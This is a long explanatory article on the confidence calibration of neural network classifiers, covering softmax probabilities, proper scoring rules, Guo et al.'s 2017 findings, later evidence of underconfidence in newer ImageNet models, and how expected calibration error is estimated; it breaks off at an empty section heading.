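# Confidence calibration of neural networks: what Guo et al. (2017) measured and what it leaves out

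## Background: what a classifier's probabilities are supposed to mean

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. Meteorologists were checking forecasts this way a century ago. Machine learning researchers adopted the idea for classifiers, which are models that sort an input (a photograph, an email, a tissue sample) into one of a fixed list of classes and give each class a probability.

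Calibration became a routine test for deep neural networks after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated. The paper's version of the test, confidence calibration, depends only on the class a network picks and the probability it gives that class.

### From an input to a confidence

A network that sorts animal photographs into dogs, wolves and foxes passes each photograph's pixel values through its layers. The last layer outputs three raw scores, called logits, one for each class. Logits can be any real numbers, including negative ones. For one photograph, they might be 4 for dog, 2 for wolf and 0 for fox.

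The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the total. Here e⁴ is about 54.6, e² is about 7.4 and e⁰ is exactly 1, for a total of 63.0. Division gives 0.87 for dog, 0.12 for wolf and 0.02 for fox, which add up to slightly more than one because of rounding. These three numbers form the probability vector. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here dog, and the confidence is that probability, here 0.87. With three classes, the confidence can never be lower than one third.

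Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, and a class whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

Softmax turns any three numbers into positive fractions that sum to one, so the 0.87 need not match how often the network is right. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.98, but the network still predicts a dog. If we doubled the logits for every photograph, the network would make the same predictions, so we couldn't use its accuracy to tell which set of confidences to believe.

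### The rain forecaster

What would make 0.87 the right number? Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, approach the question through a meteorologist who puts the probability of rain on a particular day at 0.7. Whether or not it rains, that day alone cannot show that 0.7 was correct. But one can collect all the days on which she gave 0.7 and count how many were wet. If there were D such days, rain should have fallen on about 0.7 × D of them, and the same must hold for every other probability she uses. Writing Y = 1 for rain, and reading the vertical bar as "given that", the condition for a yes/no event is

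P(Y = 1 | forecast = q) = q, for every value q.

Calibration applies to classifiers with two classes. If a spam filter gives each email in a group a 0.7 probability of being spam, 70% of them should be spam.

*Classifier calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2023) reprints an early check of this kind, which the American forecaster Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. It groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20 and 29%, or 23%, which is within the stated range. It followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were too low. The two highest groups contained one forecast each, and it rained both times, but one forecast is too few to judge a group by.

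Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, not of a single prediction, and it depends on how the group is chosen. Suppose the meteorologist forecasts a 0.7 chance of rain on 100 winter days and 100 summer days, and it rains on 90 of the winter days and 50 of the summer days. It rained on 140 of the 200 days, or 70%, so her 0.7 forecasts are perfectly calibrated over the whole set. But for a farmer who needs them only in summer, "0.7" means a 50% chance of rain. Her forecasts are too low in winter and too high in summer, and these errors cancel when the seasons are pooled.

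A forecaster could keep splitting days into narrower groups until one contained only days exactly like tomorrow. The frequency of rain in that group would be the ideal forecast, but nobody ever observes it. At the other extreme, a forecaster in a place where it rains on 30% of days could forecast a 0.3 probability of rain every day. Her forecasts would be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Forecasts therefore need both calibration and refinement, the ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

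### What people do with a calibrated number

The simplest use of a classifier's probabilities is to decide when not to rely on the model. Guo and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses disease and should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low. Suppose a hospital accepts the network's diagnosis without a doctor's review only when its confidence is 0.9 or higher. If the confidences are calibrated, the hospital can expect at most about one in ten of those diagnoses to be wrong. Guo and colleagues also describe a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its detection network cannot confidently tell whether something is blocking the road. Combining sources in this way requires confidences that mean the same thing for every source. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) argues that any model whose output affects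 people should estimate its confidence, so that they can tell a random guess from a sound prediction.

Other decisions require weighing one kind of mistake against another. Suppose a needless treatment does four times as much harm as a missed one, and a patient has the disease with probability p. If a missed treatment counts as 1 unit of harm, treating has an expected harm of 4 × (1 − p) and not treating has an expected harm of p, so treating is better when p exceeds 0.8. Silva Filho and colleagues derive the same threshold for any classifier whose errors have these relative harms. But the rule is reliable only if p is accurate. If only 60% of the patients to whom the model assigns 0.8 have the disease, treating them does 1.6 units of harm on average, compared with 0.6 for not treating them.

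Some decisions need accurate probabilities, not just a correct ranking of cases from most to least likely. *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) showed this using the records of a charity that spent $0.68 on each request for a donation. Writing to a person is worthwhile when the probability of a gift times its likely size is more than $0.68. The probability must be above 6.8% for someone likely to give $10, but only above 1.7% for someone likely to give $40. Because the threshold varies from person to person, a ranking doesn't show who is above theirs. Accuracy is an even poorer guide. Only about 5% of the people in the records donated, and a standard decision-tree program, which simplifies its tree to maximise accuracy, produced a tree that made the same prediction for everybody. Its predictions were right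 95% of the time, but they couldn't help the charity choose whom to write to.

### Scoring a single prediction

Checking whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies takes many predictions. A scoring rule instead assigns a number to each prediction once the outcome is known, and these numbers can be averaged. Two scoring rules are common in the literature on calibration, and lower scores are better for both.

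Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. The Brier score is the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between the class's probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. It runs from 0 to 2, although many authors now halve it. For the photograph with probabilities 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, the scores depend on the animal as follows.

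| True class | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Wolf | 2.14 | 1.53 |
| Fox | 4.14 | 1.73 |

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He worried that forecasters who know how they will be scored start "playing the system" by reporting whatever will score well, even if it isn't what they expect to happen. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this. Such a score is now called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

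The Brier score passes this test, and a few lines of algebra show it. Let the true chance of rain be 0.7 and let the forecaster report q. If it rains, her score is 2(1 − q)²; if it stays dry, it is 2q². On average she gets

0.7 × 2(1 − q)² + 0.3 × 2q² = 2(q − 0.7)² + 0.42.

The squared term is zero only at q = 0.7, so reporting 0.7 gives the lowest average penalty, 0.42. The average rises to 0.50 for a report of 0.9 and to 0.60 for a claim of certainty. Log loss is also lowest at 0.7, where it averages 0.61, compared with 0.76 at 0.9. For a claim of certainty the average is infinite, because it will sometimes be dry, an outcome the forecast gave zero probability, and the logarithm of zero is unbounded.

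Some sensible-looking scores reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast probability of rain, q, and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects an average penalty of 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the forecaster does best by reporting that rain is certain.

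Log loss is proper even though, in any single case, it ignores how the model spreads the remaining probability over the wrong classes, an objection that Silva Filho and colleagues discuss. If class 1 is the true class, the vectors (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) get identical scores. But properness concerns the average score over a population. If 80% of cases belong to class 1 and 20% to class 2, the first vector has an average loss of 0.50 and the second 0.64, because the second does worse whenever class 2 is the true class.

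Proper scores also depend on more than calibration. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart but knew the overall frequency could have given 0.3 every time. Those forecasts would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.42, which is far worse.

### Training, calibration and test data

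Neural networks usually learn by minimising log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log likelihood. Log loss is strictly proper, but this guarantees calibration only for a network that minimises the expected loss over all the cases that might arise. Training lowers the average loss over a finite set of examples, and a large network can fit those examples almost perfectly. Its confidence on them is then a poor guide to how often it will be right about new ones.

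Researchers divide their labelled data into three sets, the first of which is the training set, used to fit the network's weights. They use the second, a calibration set that the network has not trained on, to adjust the finished model's probabilities, a step known as recalibration. They then measure the result on a test set that was used in neither step. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, explain the problem with recalibrating on the training data. If the model has learned to separate the positive training examples from the negative ones without error, the adjustment that best fits those examples maps every score to either 0 or 1, which would make every prediction a certainty.

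The calibration set can be much smaller than the training set because recalibration estimates far fewer quantities than training does. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained on 4,000 cases, calibrated on 1,000, and tested on between 4,366 and 35,222. Guo and colleagues point out that researchers can calibrate on the validation data they already hold back for choosing a network's settings. They also assume that the training, calibration and test sets come from the same distribution. A model that is well calibrated on test photographs from one camera may not be well calibrated on photographs from another.

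### Calibration before 2017

For decades, meteorologists, statisticians and psychologists studied this. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general description of proper scoring rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and in the 1970s others developed them into a method for judging forecasts and a foundation for the theory of subjective probability.

Machine learning researchers came to calibration through models whose outputs were plainly not probabilities. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two classes and outputs a signed score that grows with distance from the boundary. Platt (1999) fitted a sigmoid to convert a trained machine's scores to probabilities. Zadrozny and Elkan worked on naive Bayes, which treats each piece of evidence about a case as independent. The evidence usually overlaps, so the method counts some of it more than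 once and its scores cluster near 0 and 1. Zadrozny and Elkan sorted the training examples by score into ten bins of equal size and replaced each score with the fraction of positives in its bin. In *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates* (2002), they handled problems with more than two classes by splitting them into yes/no problems.

Neural networks seemed not to need recalibration. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared ten learning methods on eight yes/no problems and plotted observed frequencies against predicted probabilities. Predictions from support vector machines and boosted trees were too far from 0 and 1, while those from naive Bayes were too close. The points for neural networks lay near the diagonal, where prediction and frequency agree. Recalibration helped the networks a little on one of the eight problems, and Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana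 thought it might do slight harm on the others.

The 2005 result is narrower than its reputation suggests. Every problem had two classes, and every model learned from 4,000 cases. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also trained many variants of each method and plotted only the best-calibrated one for each problem, so the plots show how well calibrated a network could be rather than how well calibrated a typical one was. Guo and colleagues nonetheless compared their own results with this finding, and reported "great surprise" that it no longer held.

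## What Guo et al. defined and found, and whether it still holds

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had tested networks on yes/no problems, where there is only one probability to check. Some of the networks in the 2017 study chose among 1,000 classes and so produced 1,000 probabilities for every input, but Guo and colleagues checked only the highest.

### The definition

Write Y for the true class of an input, Ŷ for the class the network predicts and P̂ for its confidence. Guo and colleagues call a network perfectly calibrated if

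P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A network has confidence calibration if, among all predictions it makes with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. If it makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. Some papers call this condition top-label calibration, but Gupta and Ramdas use that name for a stricter condition.

The definition turns a problem with many classes into a yes/no problem. The event is "the prediction is correct", the forecast is the confidence, and the condition is the same as for the rain forecaster. Only the confidence appears to the right of the vertical bar, so two photographs with a confidence of 0.8 belong to the same group even if the network labels one a dog and the other a fox. The condition also leaves out the probabilities of the classes that the network did not pick.

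Guo and colleagues acknowledge that no real network is perfectly calibrated. Even if one were, nobody could confirm it from a finite test set, because confidence can take any value up to 1 and hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value. Estimating accuracy at a given confidence therefore requires pooling predictions with similar confidences.

### Reading a reliability diagram

Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal-width bins (15 in their main results) and sort the predictions into them by confidence. For each bin they compute the average confidence and the accuracy, which is the fraction of predictions that are correct. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. If the network is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The network is overconfident where points fall below the diagonal, because it is right less often than its confidence implies,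 and underconfident where they fall above it.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 photographs and wider bins.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 50 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.04, underconfident |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02, overconfident |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10, overconfident |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 600 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10, overconfident |

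The diagram for this network would have four points, one just above the diagonal and three below it. It would not show that the last point represents twelve times as many predictions as the first. A reliability diagram is therefore easier to interpret beside a histogram of the confidences, and Guo and colleagues print the two together in their first figure.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

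ECE = Σ (number in bin ÷ total) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|.

For the example, this gives 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.085, or 8.5%. Guo and colleagues also report the largest single gap, the maximum calibration error, which is 0.10 here. Both numbers depend on the choice of bins.

ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a network that is 8.5 points too confident everywhere gets the same score as one that is 8.5 points too cautious everywhere. However, overconfidence can't contribute more to the score than the network's error rate. The network in the example is right on 722 of the 1,000 photographs, so even if it gave every prediction a confidence of 1, its confidence would exceed its accuracy by only 27.8 points. An ECE above the error rate must therefore include some underconfidence.

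### Nineteen networks before any adjustment

Guo and colleagues measured calibration for 19 combinations of dataset and network, 15 with images and four with text. They mainly compare two convolutional networks, which find patterns by passing small learned filters across an image. LeNet-5, a 1998 design, has five layers. ResNet-110, based on a 2016 design, has 110 layers, with shortcuts that carry signals past some of them. Both learned to sort the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes.

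The table gives eight of the 19 results, all before any recalibration.

| Dataset | Network | Test error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | LeNet-5 | 44.92% | 4.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 27.83% | 16.53% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | LeNet-5 | 15.57% | 3.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 6.21% | 4.60% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | ResNet-152 | 22.31% | 5.48% |
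| 20 News (articles, 20 classes) | 3-layer text network | 20.06% | 8.02% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-152 | 1.98% | 0.44% |
| Reuters (articles, 8 classes) | 3-layer text network | 2.97% | 0.85% |

On CIFAR-100, the old network made far more mistakes than the ResNet, but its confidence matched its accuracy much more closely. The ResNet classified 72% of the test images correctly and had an ECE of 16.53%. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 89%.

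Guo and colleagues say ECE is typically between 4 and 10%, and 11 of the 19 results fall in that range. The four results above 10% all come from CIFAR-100. Miscalibration also appeared in text networks of two non-convolutional designs.

ECE was below 1% on SVHN and Reuters, but Guo and colleagues point out that error was also very low on these two datasets, so the ratio of ECE to error was comparable to the ratio elsewhere. A network that errs on 2% of its inputs can be overconfident by at most 2 percentage points on average. On CIFAR-10, the gap between LeNet and the ResNet is larger by this ratio than by raw ECE. LeNet's ECE was 19% of its error rate and the ResNet's was 74%, so the ResNet was nearly as overconfident as a network with its accuracy could be.

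Newer networks did not always have a much higher ECE than older ones, though. ResNet-152 on ImageNet had an ECE only slightly higher than LeNet's on CIFAR-100. One difference between the datasets is that the networks had about 1,300 training images per class for ImageNet and 450 for CIFAR-100.

### Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

To find out what had changed since 2005, Guo and colleagues varied four features of network design and training and measured ECE each time.

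The first two experiments varied the network's size. Guo et al. trained ResNets on CIFAR-100 with 64 filters in each layer and varied the number of layers. Then they fixed the depth at 14 layers and varied the number of filters per layer. ECE grew substantially with both depth and filter count, even though larger networks can classify more accurately. The smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated too.

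Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network during training, which helped make very deep networks practical. Guo and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network with and without it. Batch normalization made the network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated at both low and high learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights).

Weight decay penalizes large weights, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. The best ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much of it as those of earlier years. In a 110-layer ResNet, Guo and colleagues found that less weight decay led to a higher ECE. Calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well past the amount that gave the best accuracy, so an engineer who tunes this setting for accuracy alone will use too little for the best calibration.

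Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality", but in their conclusion they describe the same factors as having "strong effects" on calibration. The cautious wording fits the evidence better. Each experiment changes one feature and holds others fixed, which is reasonable evidence that the feature matters for that network. The experiments don't establish that these four features account for the difference in calibration between 2005 and 2017, because the tasks, datasets and number of classes also changed. They also don't explain how a deeper network becomes overconfident.

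### Overfitting in the probabilities

To study the mechanism behind miscalibration, Guo and colleagues tracked the test error and test log loss of a single network, a 110-layer ResNet, as it trained on CIFAR-100. Both dropped sharply after 250 passes through the training data, when the learning rate was cut to a tenth of its earlier value. Log loss then rose, while error continued to fall, from 29% to 27%.

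A made-up example shows how accuracy and log loss can rise together. Suppose a network is right on 71 of 100 images, giving the true class a probability of 0.8 on those and 0.1 on the other 29. Its average log loss is 0.83. After more training, it is right on 73 images, and it gives the true class a probability of 0.98 when it is right and 0.01 when it is wrong. Its average log loss rises to 1.26 because the loss on each mistake has doubled.

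Training pushes a network this way because, once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident. If the photograph with logits 4, 2 and 0 for dog, wolf and fox does show a dog, doubling the logits cuts the log loss from 0.14 to 0.02. If a new photograph with the same logits shows a wolf, doubling them raises the loss from 2.14 to 4.02. But by this stage the network gets almost none of its training photographs wrong, so doubling the logits lowers the loss on nearly all of them. Larger networks reach this stage more easily, which fits the results on depth and width.

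Guo and colleagues conclude that the network learns to classify better "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". Learning theory at the time suggested that very large networks with little regularization (weight decay and other restraints on fitting the training data) should do badly on new data, yet they classified it well. Guo and colleagues' explanation is that these networks do overfit, but in their probabilities rather than their classifications.

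One training curve is weak evidence for a general explanation. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tested a more precise version of the explanation on several network designs. They split the ECE on test data into the ECE on training data and the difference between test and training ECE. Networks trained with log loss were almost perfectly calibrated on their training data throughout training, even when they still misclassified many training images. The difference between test and training ECE was no larger than the difference between test and training error. If both patterns hold, a network that has about the same error on new data as on its training data will be well calibrated.

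Carrell and colleagues trained a network to tell cars from trucks using 10,000 synthetic images, each used 100 times. Early in training, its test ECE was below 0.05, although it still misclassified more than 20% of the test images. Later the test error fell and the ECE rose until it was close to the error rate, which is nearly the highest ECE that overconfidence can produce, and most predictions fell in the top confidence bin. When Carrell and colleagues instead supplied new images on every pass, the test ECE stayed at or below about 0.05. Because this comparison changes the supply of data rather than the design of the network, it tests the overfitting account more directly than Guo and colleagues' experiments did. Carrell and colleagues present both regularities as observations that hold in many natural settings, not as laws.

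*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect the same pattern. It starts from the fact that, if the loss is strictly proper, a two-class model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its probabilities would lower its expected loss. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to each case in a group, but only 60% of them are positive. Its expected log loss on the group is 0.696, and replacing every 0.7 with 0.6 would reduce this to 0.673. A deep network could make this replacement with a few extra layers, so training that minimised the loss on new data should lead to it.

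However, training minimises the loss on the training data, and Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference in calibration between generations of networks. Earlier image classifiers learned from small datasets, and their training loss differed greatly from their loss on new data. Later models train on such large datasets that the two losses are nearly equal. The theorem is rigorous, but Błasiok and colleagues describe the step from it to real networks as heuristic.

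### Better calibration by 2021

The 2017 paper is still usually summarized as "modern networks are overconfident." *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) and *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describe modern networks as "systematically overconfident" and cite Guo and colleagues for it, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) credits them with establishing this. But the networks considered modern in 2017 are now old, and the first large re-examination came only four years after the paper.

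Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, evaluated 180 image classifiers from 16 families. On ImageNet, the Vision Transformer (ViT), MLP-Mixer and BiT were all more accurate and better calibrated than the two networks Guo and colleagues had tested there. ViT and MLP-Mixer, two of the best newer models, do not use convolutions, and BiT is a family of large ResNets pretrained on a larger collection of images. Minderer and colleagues concluded that more accurate networks were not generally worse calibrated.

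Part of the older finding still held, since within most model families the larger models had slightly higher calibration error. In one comparison of two ViTs, the larger had an ECE of 0.017 and the smaller 0.010, but the larger also had a much lower error rate (11.8% against 19.4%). On images unlike the training data, larger models were usually better calibrated. Most of the 2021 models were still slightly overconfident on ordinary ImageNet images, though less so than the older models had been.

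### Underconfidence on ImageNet

The direction did change in the next group of models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three designs from around 2022 (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer). On ImageNet, the newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while the older ViT had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038.

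In the reliability diagrams, the points for the newer models lie above the diagonal, which means the models were underconfident. This rules out a return of Guo and colleagues' trade-off, which these numbers alone might suggest. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%, well below its accuracy. The pattern was the same with different numbers of bins.

Hekler and colleagues suggest that underconfidence may be preferable in medicine, where caution is often safer. But if a hospital had doctors review every diagnosis with a confidence below 0.9, they would recheck many cases that an underconfident network had diagnosed reliably.

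Underconfidence also changes how calibration responds to distribution shift, where images differ systematically from the training data. Hekler and colleagues applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and heavy compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. As the corruption worsened, all the models made more mistakes. The ECE of the older models rose, as earlier studies had found, but the ECE of the newer models fell.

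The same split appeared on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newer photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure. ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. On ImageNet-A, a much harder set of photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassified them, the older models' calibration got much worse, while the newer models' stayed roughly stable.

The newer models' ECE can fall without the models recognising unfamiliar images and adjusting to them. Shift tends to lower accuracy more than confidence, which widens the gap between the two in a model that is already overconfident but narrows it in one that starts out underconfident. Suppose a model has 86% accuracy and 77% confidence on familiar images, and fog reduces these to 76% and 73%. The gap shrinks from nine points to three, although the model has become worse at its task and no better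 at identifying its own mistakes.

Minderer and colleagues had already seen this in 2021 in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only strongly underconfident family in their study, whose calibration "paradoxically" improved as the images became more corrupted. They warned that such models are not better calibrated in general, because their confidence happens to suit a certain amount of corruption and is too low for clean images. Hekler and colleagues describe the newer models as more robust to shift. Their ImageNet-A results give this some support, since the newer models became at most slightly overconfident even there. But much of the improvement on milder shifts comes from the effect Minderer and colleagues described, in which the models' underconfidence offsets the drop in accuracy.

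The ImageNet results did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues took ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT models trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on breast ultrasound images (780), retinal scans (more than 109,000), and two datasets of intermediate size, chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. On all four datasets, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. Whether a design was older or newer made no consistent difference. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images, ECE rose along with the error rate in every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen when the ImageNet photographs were corrupted.

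### Why the direction reversed

Larger datasets and less overfitting can explain why overconfidence shrank, but not why underconfidence appeared. A network that minimises log loss on new data as well as on its training data should end up calibrated, so something else must push its confidence below its accuracy, most likely training methods that alter the labels.

Label smoothing is the simplest of these. In an ordinary label for three classes, the true class has probability 1 and the others 0, so a dog is labeled (1, 0, 0). Valdenegro-Toro gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) as a smoothed version. A network that fits the smoothed labels perfectly will give the correct class a probability of 0.8 even on images it never gets wrong, so it will be underconfident.

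Minderer and colleagues tested this directly by training the same network on ImageNet with different amounts of label smoothing. More smoothing led to lower confidence. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the underconfident family, was also the only one in their study trained with label smoothing. They argue that smoothing only lowers a network's confidence and does not make that confidence a better guide to which predictions are doubtful. A smoothed network can therefore look well calibrated if the shift happens to cancel its overconfidence on a particular test set.

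Mixup has a related effect. It blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion, so an image that is 70% dog and 30% wolf gets the label 0.7 dog and 0.3 wolf. Valdenegro-Toro describes it as a form of label smoothing that varies from one example to the next, and reports that it improves both calibration and accuracy in experiments. Lowering confidence this way helps a network that would otherwise be overconfident, but it could make a network underconfident if overfitting had not already made it overconfident.

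Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general collection before training on the task itself, is a weaker candidate. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. More images made the models more accurate but did not consistently affect their calibration. Hekler and colleagues' ViT was pretrained on the large version of ImageNet before training on the standard one, as were their ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, but unlike them, it was not underconfident. BEiT and EVA were pretrained by filling in hidden parts of images, but ConvNeXt, which was also underconfident, was not.

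Architecture doesn't separate the two groups either, since ConvNeXt is convolutional while BEiT and EVA are transformers. This and the medical results count against Minderer and colleagues' suggestion that the good calibration they found in 2021 was due to the absence of convolutions.

By elimination, the training procedure is the best explanation, but this rests on six models. Hekler and colleagues did not test causes. They list architecture, pretraining data, and heavier augmentation and regularization as possibilities, and note that separating them would take large training runs that change only one factor at a time. They take the medical results as a sign that the models' robustness on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on large numbers of similar images, rather than from design. That is compatible with Minderer and colleagues' finding only if the similarity of the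 images matters more than their number.

### Measurements from 2026

The underconfidence on ImageNet also appears outside Hekler and colleagues' selection. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured an ECE of 0.262 before recalibration for EVA-02-Large, a successor to EVA and one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, but the model is right about 90% of the time and its confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most about 0.10 of the score. At least 0.16 must be underconfidence. This ECE is larger than any that Guo and colleagues found in their 19 unadjusted networks, and it comes mostly from underconfidence, whereas they found overconfidence.

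Very high confidences are still common, but they don't prove overconfidence. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on preventing others from copying a classifier through its outputs, reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, and 0.9996 for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. It presents these figures as evidence that well-trained networks are overconfident. But a median describes only the more confident half of the predictions, and if a network is right on 95% of its inputs, that half could be almost entirely correct. Showing overconfidence requires comparing the confidences with accuracies.

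Elsewhere overconfidence persists, and overfitting still appears to cause some of it. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven models that rebuild three-dimensional scenes from images and estimate their own error at each pixel. The models were overconfident wherever the data allowed a check, and most overconfident where their confidence was highest. When the researchers trained a model's error estimator until it stopped improving, it was calibrated on the training images but overconfident on new ones, as Carrell and colleagues had found for classifiers.

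A single model can also err in both directions. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* tested three tumour-outlining models on scans from two outside collections of patients. Two of the models were overconfident on one collection and underconfident on the other. ECE did not show this reversal because it has no sign. The study recommends that work on distribution shift present reliability curves rather than a single number.

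For language models, the stage of training matters more for calibration than size does. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters the same questions many times and took the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Models trained only to predict text, using log loss, were nearly all well calibrated when they answered directly, the small ones about as well as the large ones. Many models further trained to follow instructions were overconfident. The researchers also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The original and a version trained on example answers with log loss were fairly well calibrated. The third, which had also gone through Direct Preference Optimization, was much worse calibrated. That method trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, and its loss is not a proper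 scoring rule.

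## How expected calibration error is estimated, and how it misleads

Most of the findings above rest on ECE, and every published ECE is an estimate. Guo and colleagues define the quantity it estimates as the expected gap between accuracy and confidence,

E[ |P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) − p| ],

where the outer average runs over all the confidences the network produces, each as often as it occurs. The binned formula approximates this by averaging the bins' gaps, weighted by bin size. Maximum calibration error, the largest of those gaps, estimates the worst gap at any confidence.

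### Ten predictions, four answers

Suppose a network makes ten predictions with confidences 0.55, 0.58, 0.62, 0.68, 0.74, 0.78, 0.85, 0.91, 0.93 and 0.96, and gets the ones at 0.58, 0.68 and 0.93 wrong. We can estimate its expected calibration error by grouping the predictions into bins of width 0.2.

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.565 | 0.50 | 0.065 |
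| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.705 | 0.75 | 0.045 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 4 | 0.9125 | 0.75 | 0.1625 |

ECE is 0.2 × 0.065 + 0.4 × 0.045 + 0.4 × 0.1625 = 0.096, and maximum calibration error is 0.163. Grouping the same ten predictions into different bins can change both values.

| Bins | ECE | Maximum calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One bin for everything | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Width 0.2 | 0.096 | 0.163 |
| Width 0.1 | 0.186 | 0.267 |
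| One bin per prediction | 0.378 | 0.930 |

Splitting a bin never lowers ECE, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a wide bin but count separately in narrower ones. The bottom row is not a useful measure of calibration because each bin holds a single prediction. Its accuracy is therefore either 0 or 1, and the gap can be large even when the confidence is well calibrated. The top row compares only average confidence with overall accuracy, so it misses errors that cancel.

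Maximum calibration error is more fragile than ECE because one sparse bin can determine it. When Guo and colleagues recalibrated a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 with a Bayesian binning method, its ECE fell from 4.60% to 0.54%, but its maximum calibration error rose from 34% to 73%. With an ECE of 0.54%, the bin with the 73% gap can hold at most 74 of the 10,000 test images. Guo and colleagues warn that the measure seems very sensitive to the choice of bins and poorly suited to small test sets.

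### Real gaps that cancel inside a bin

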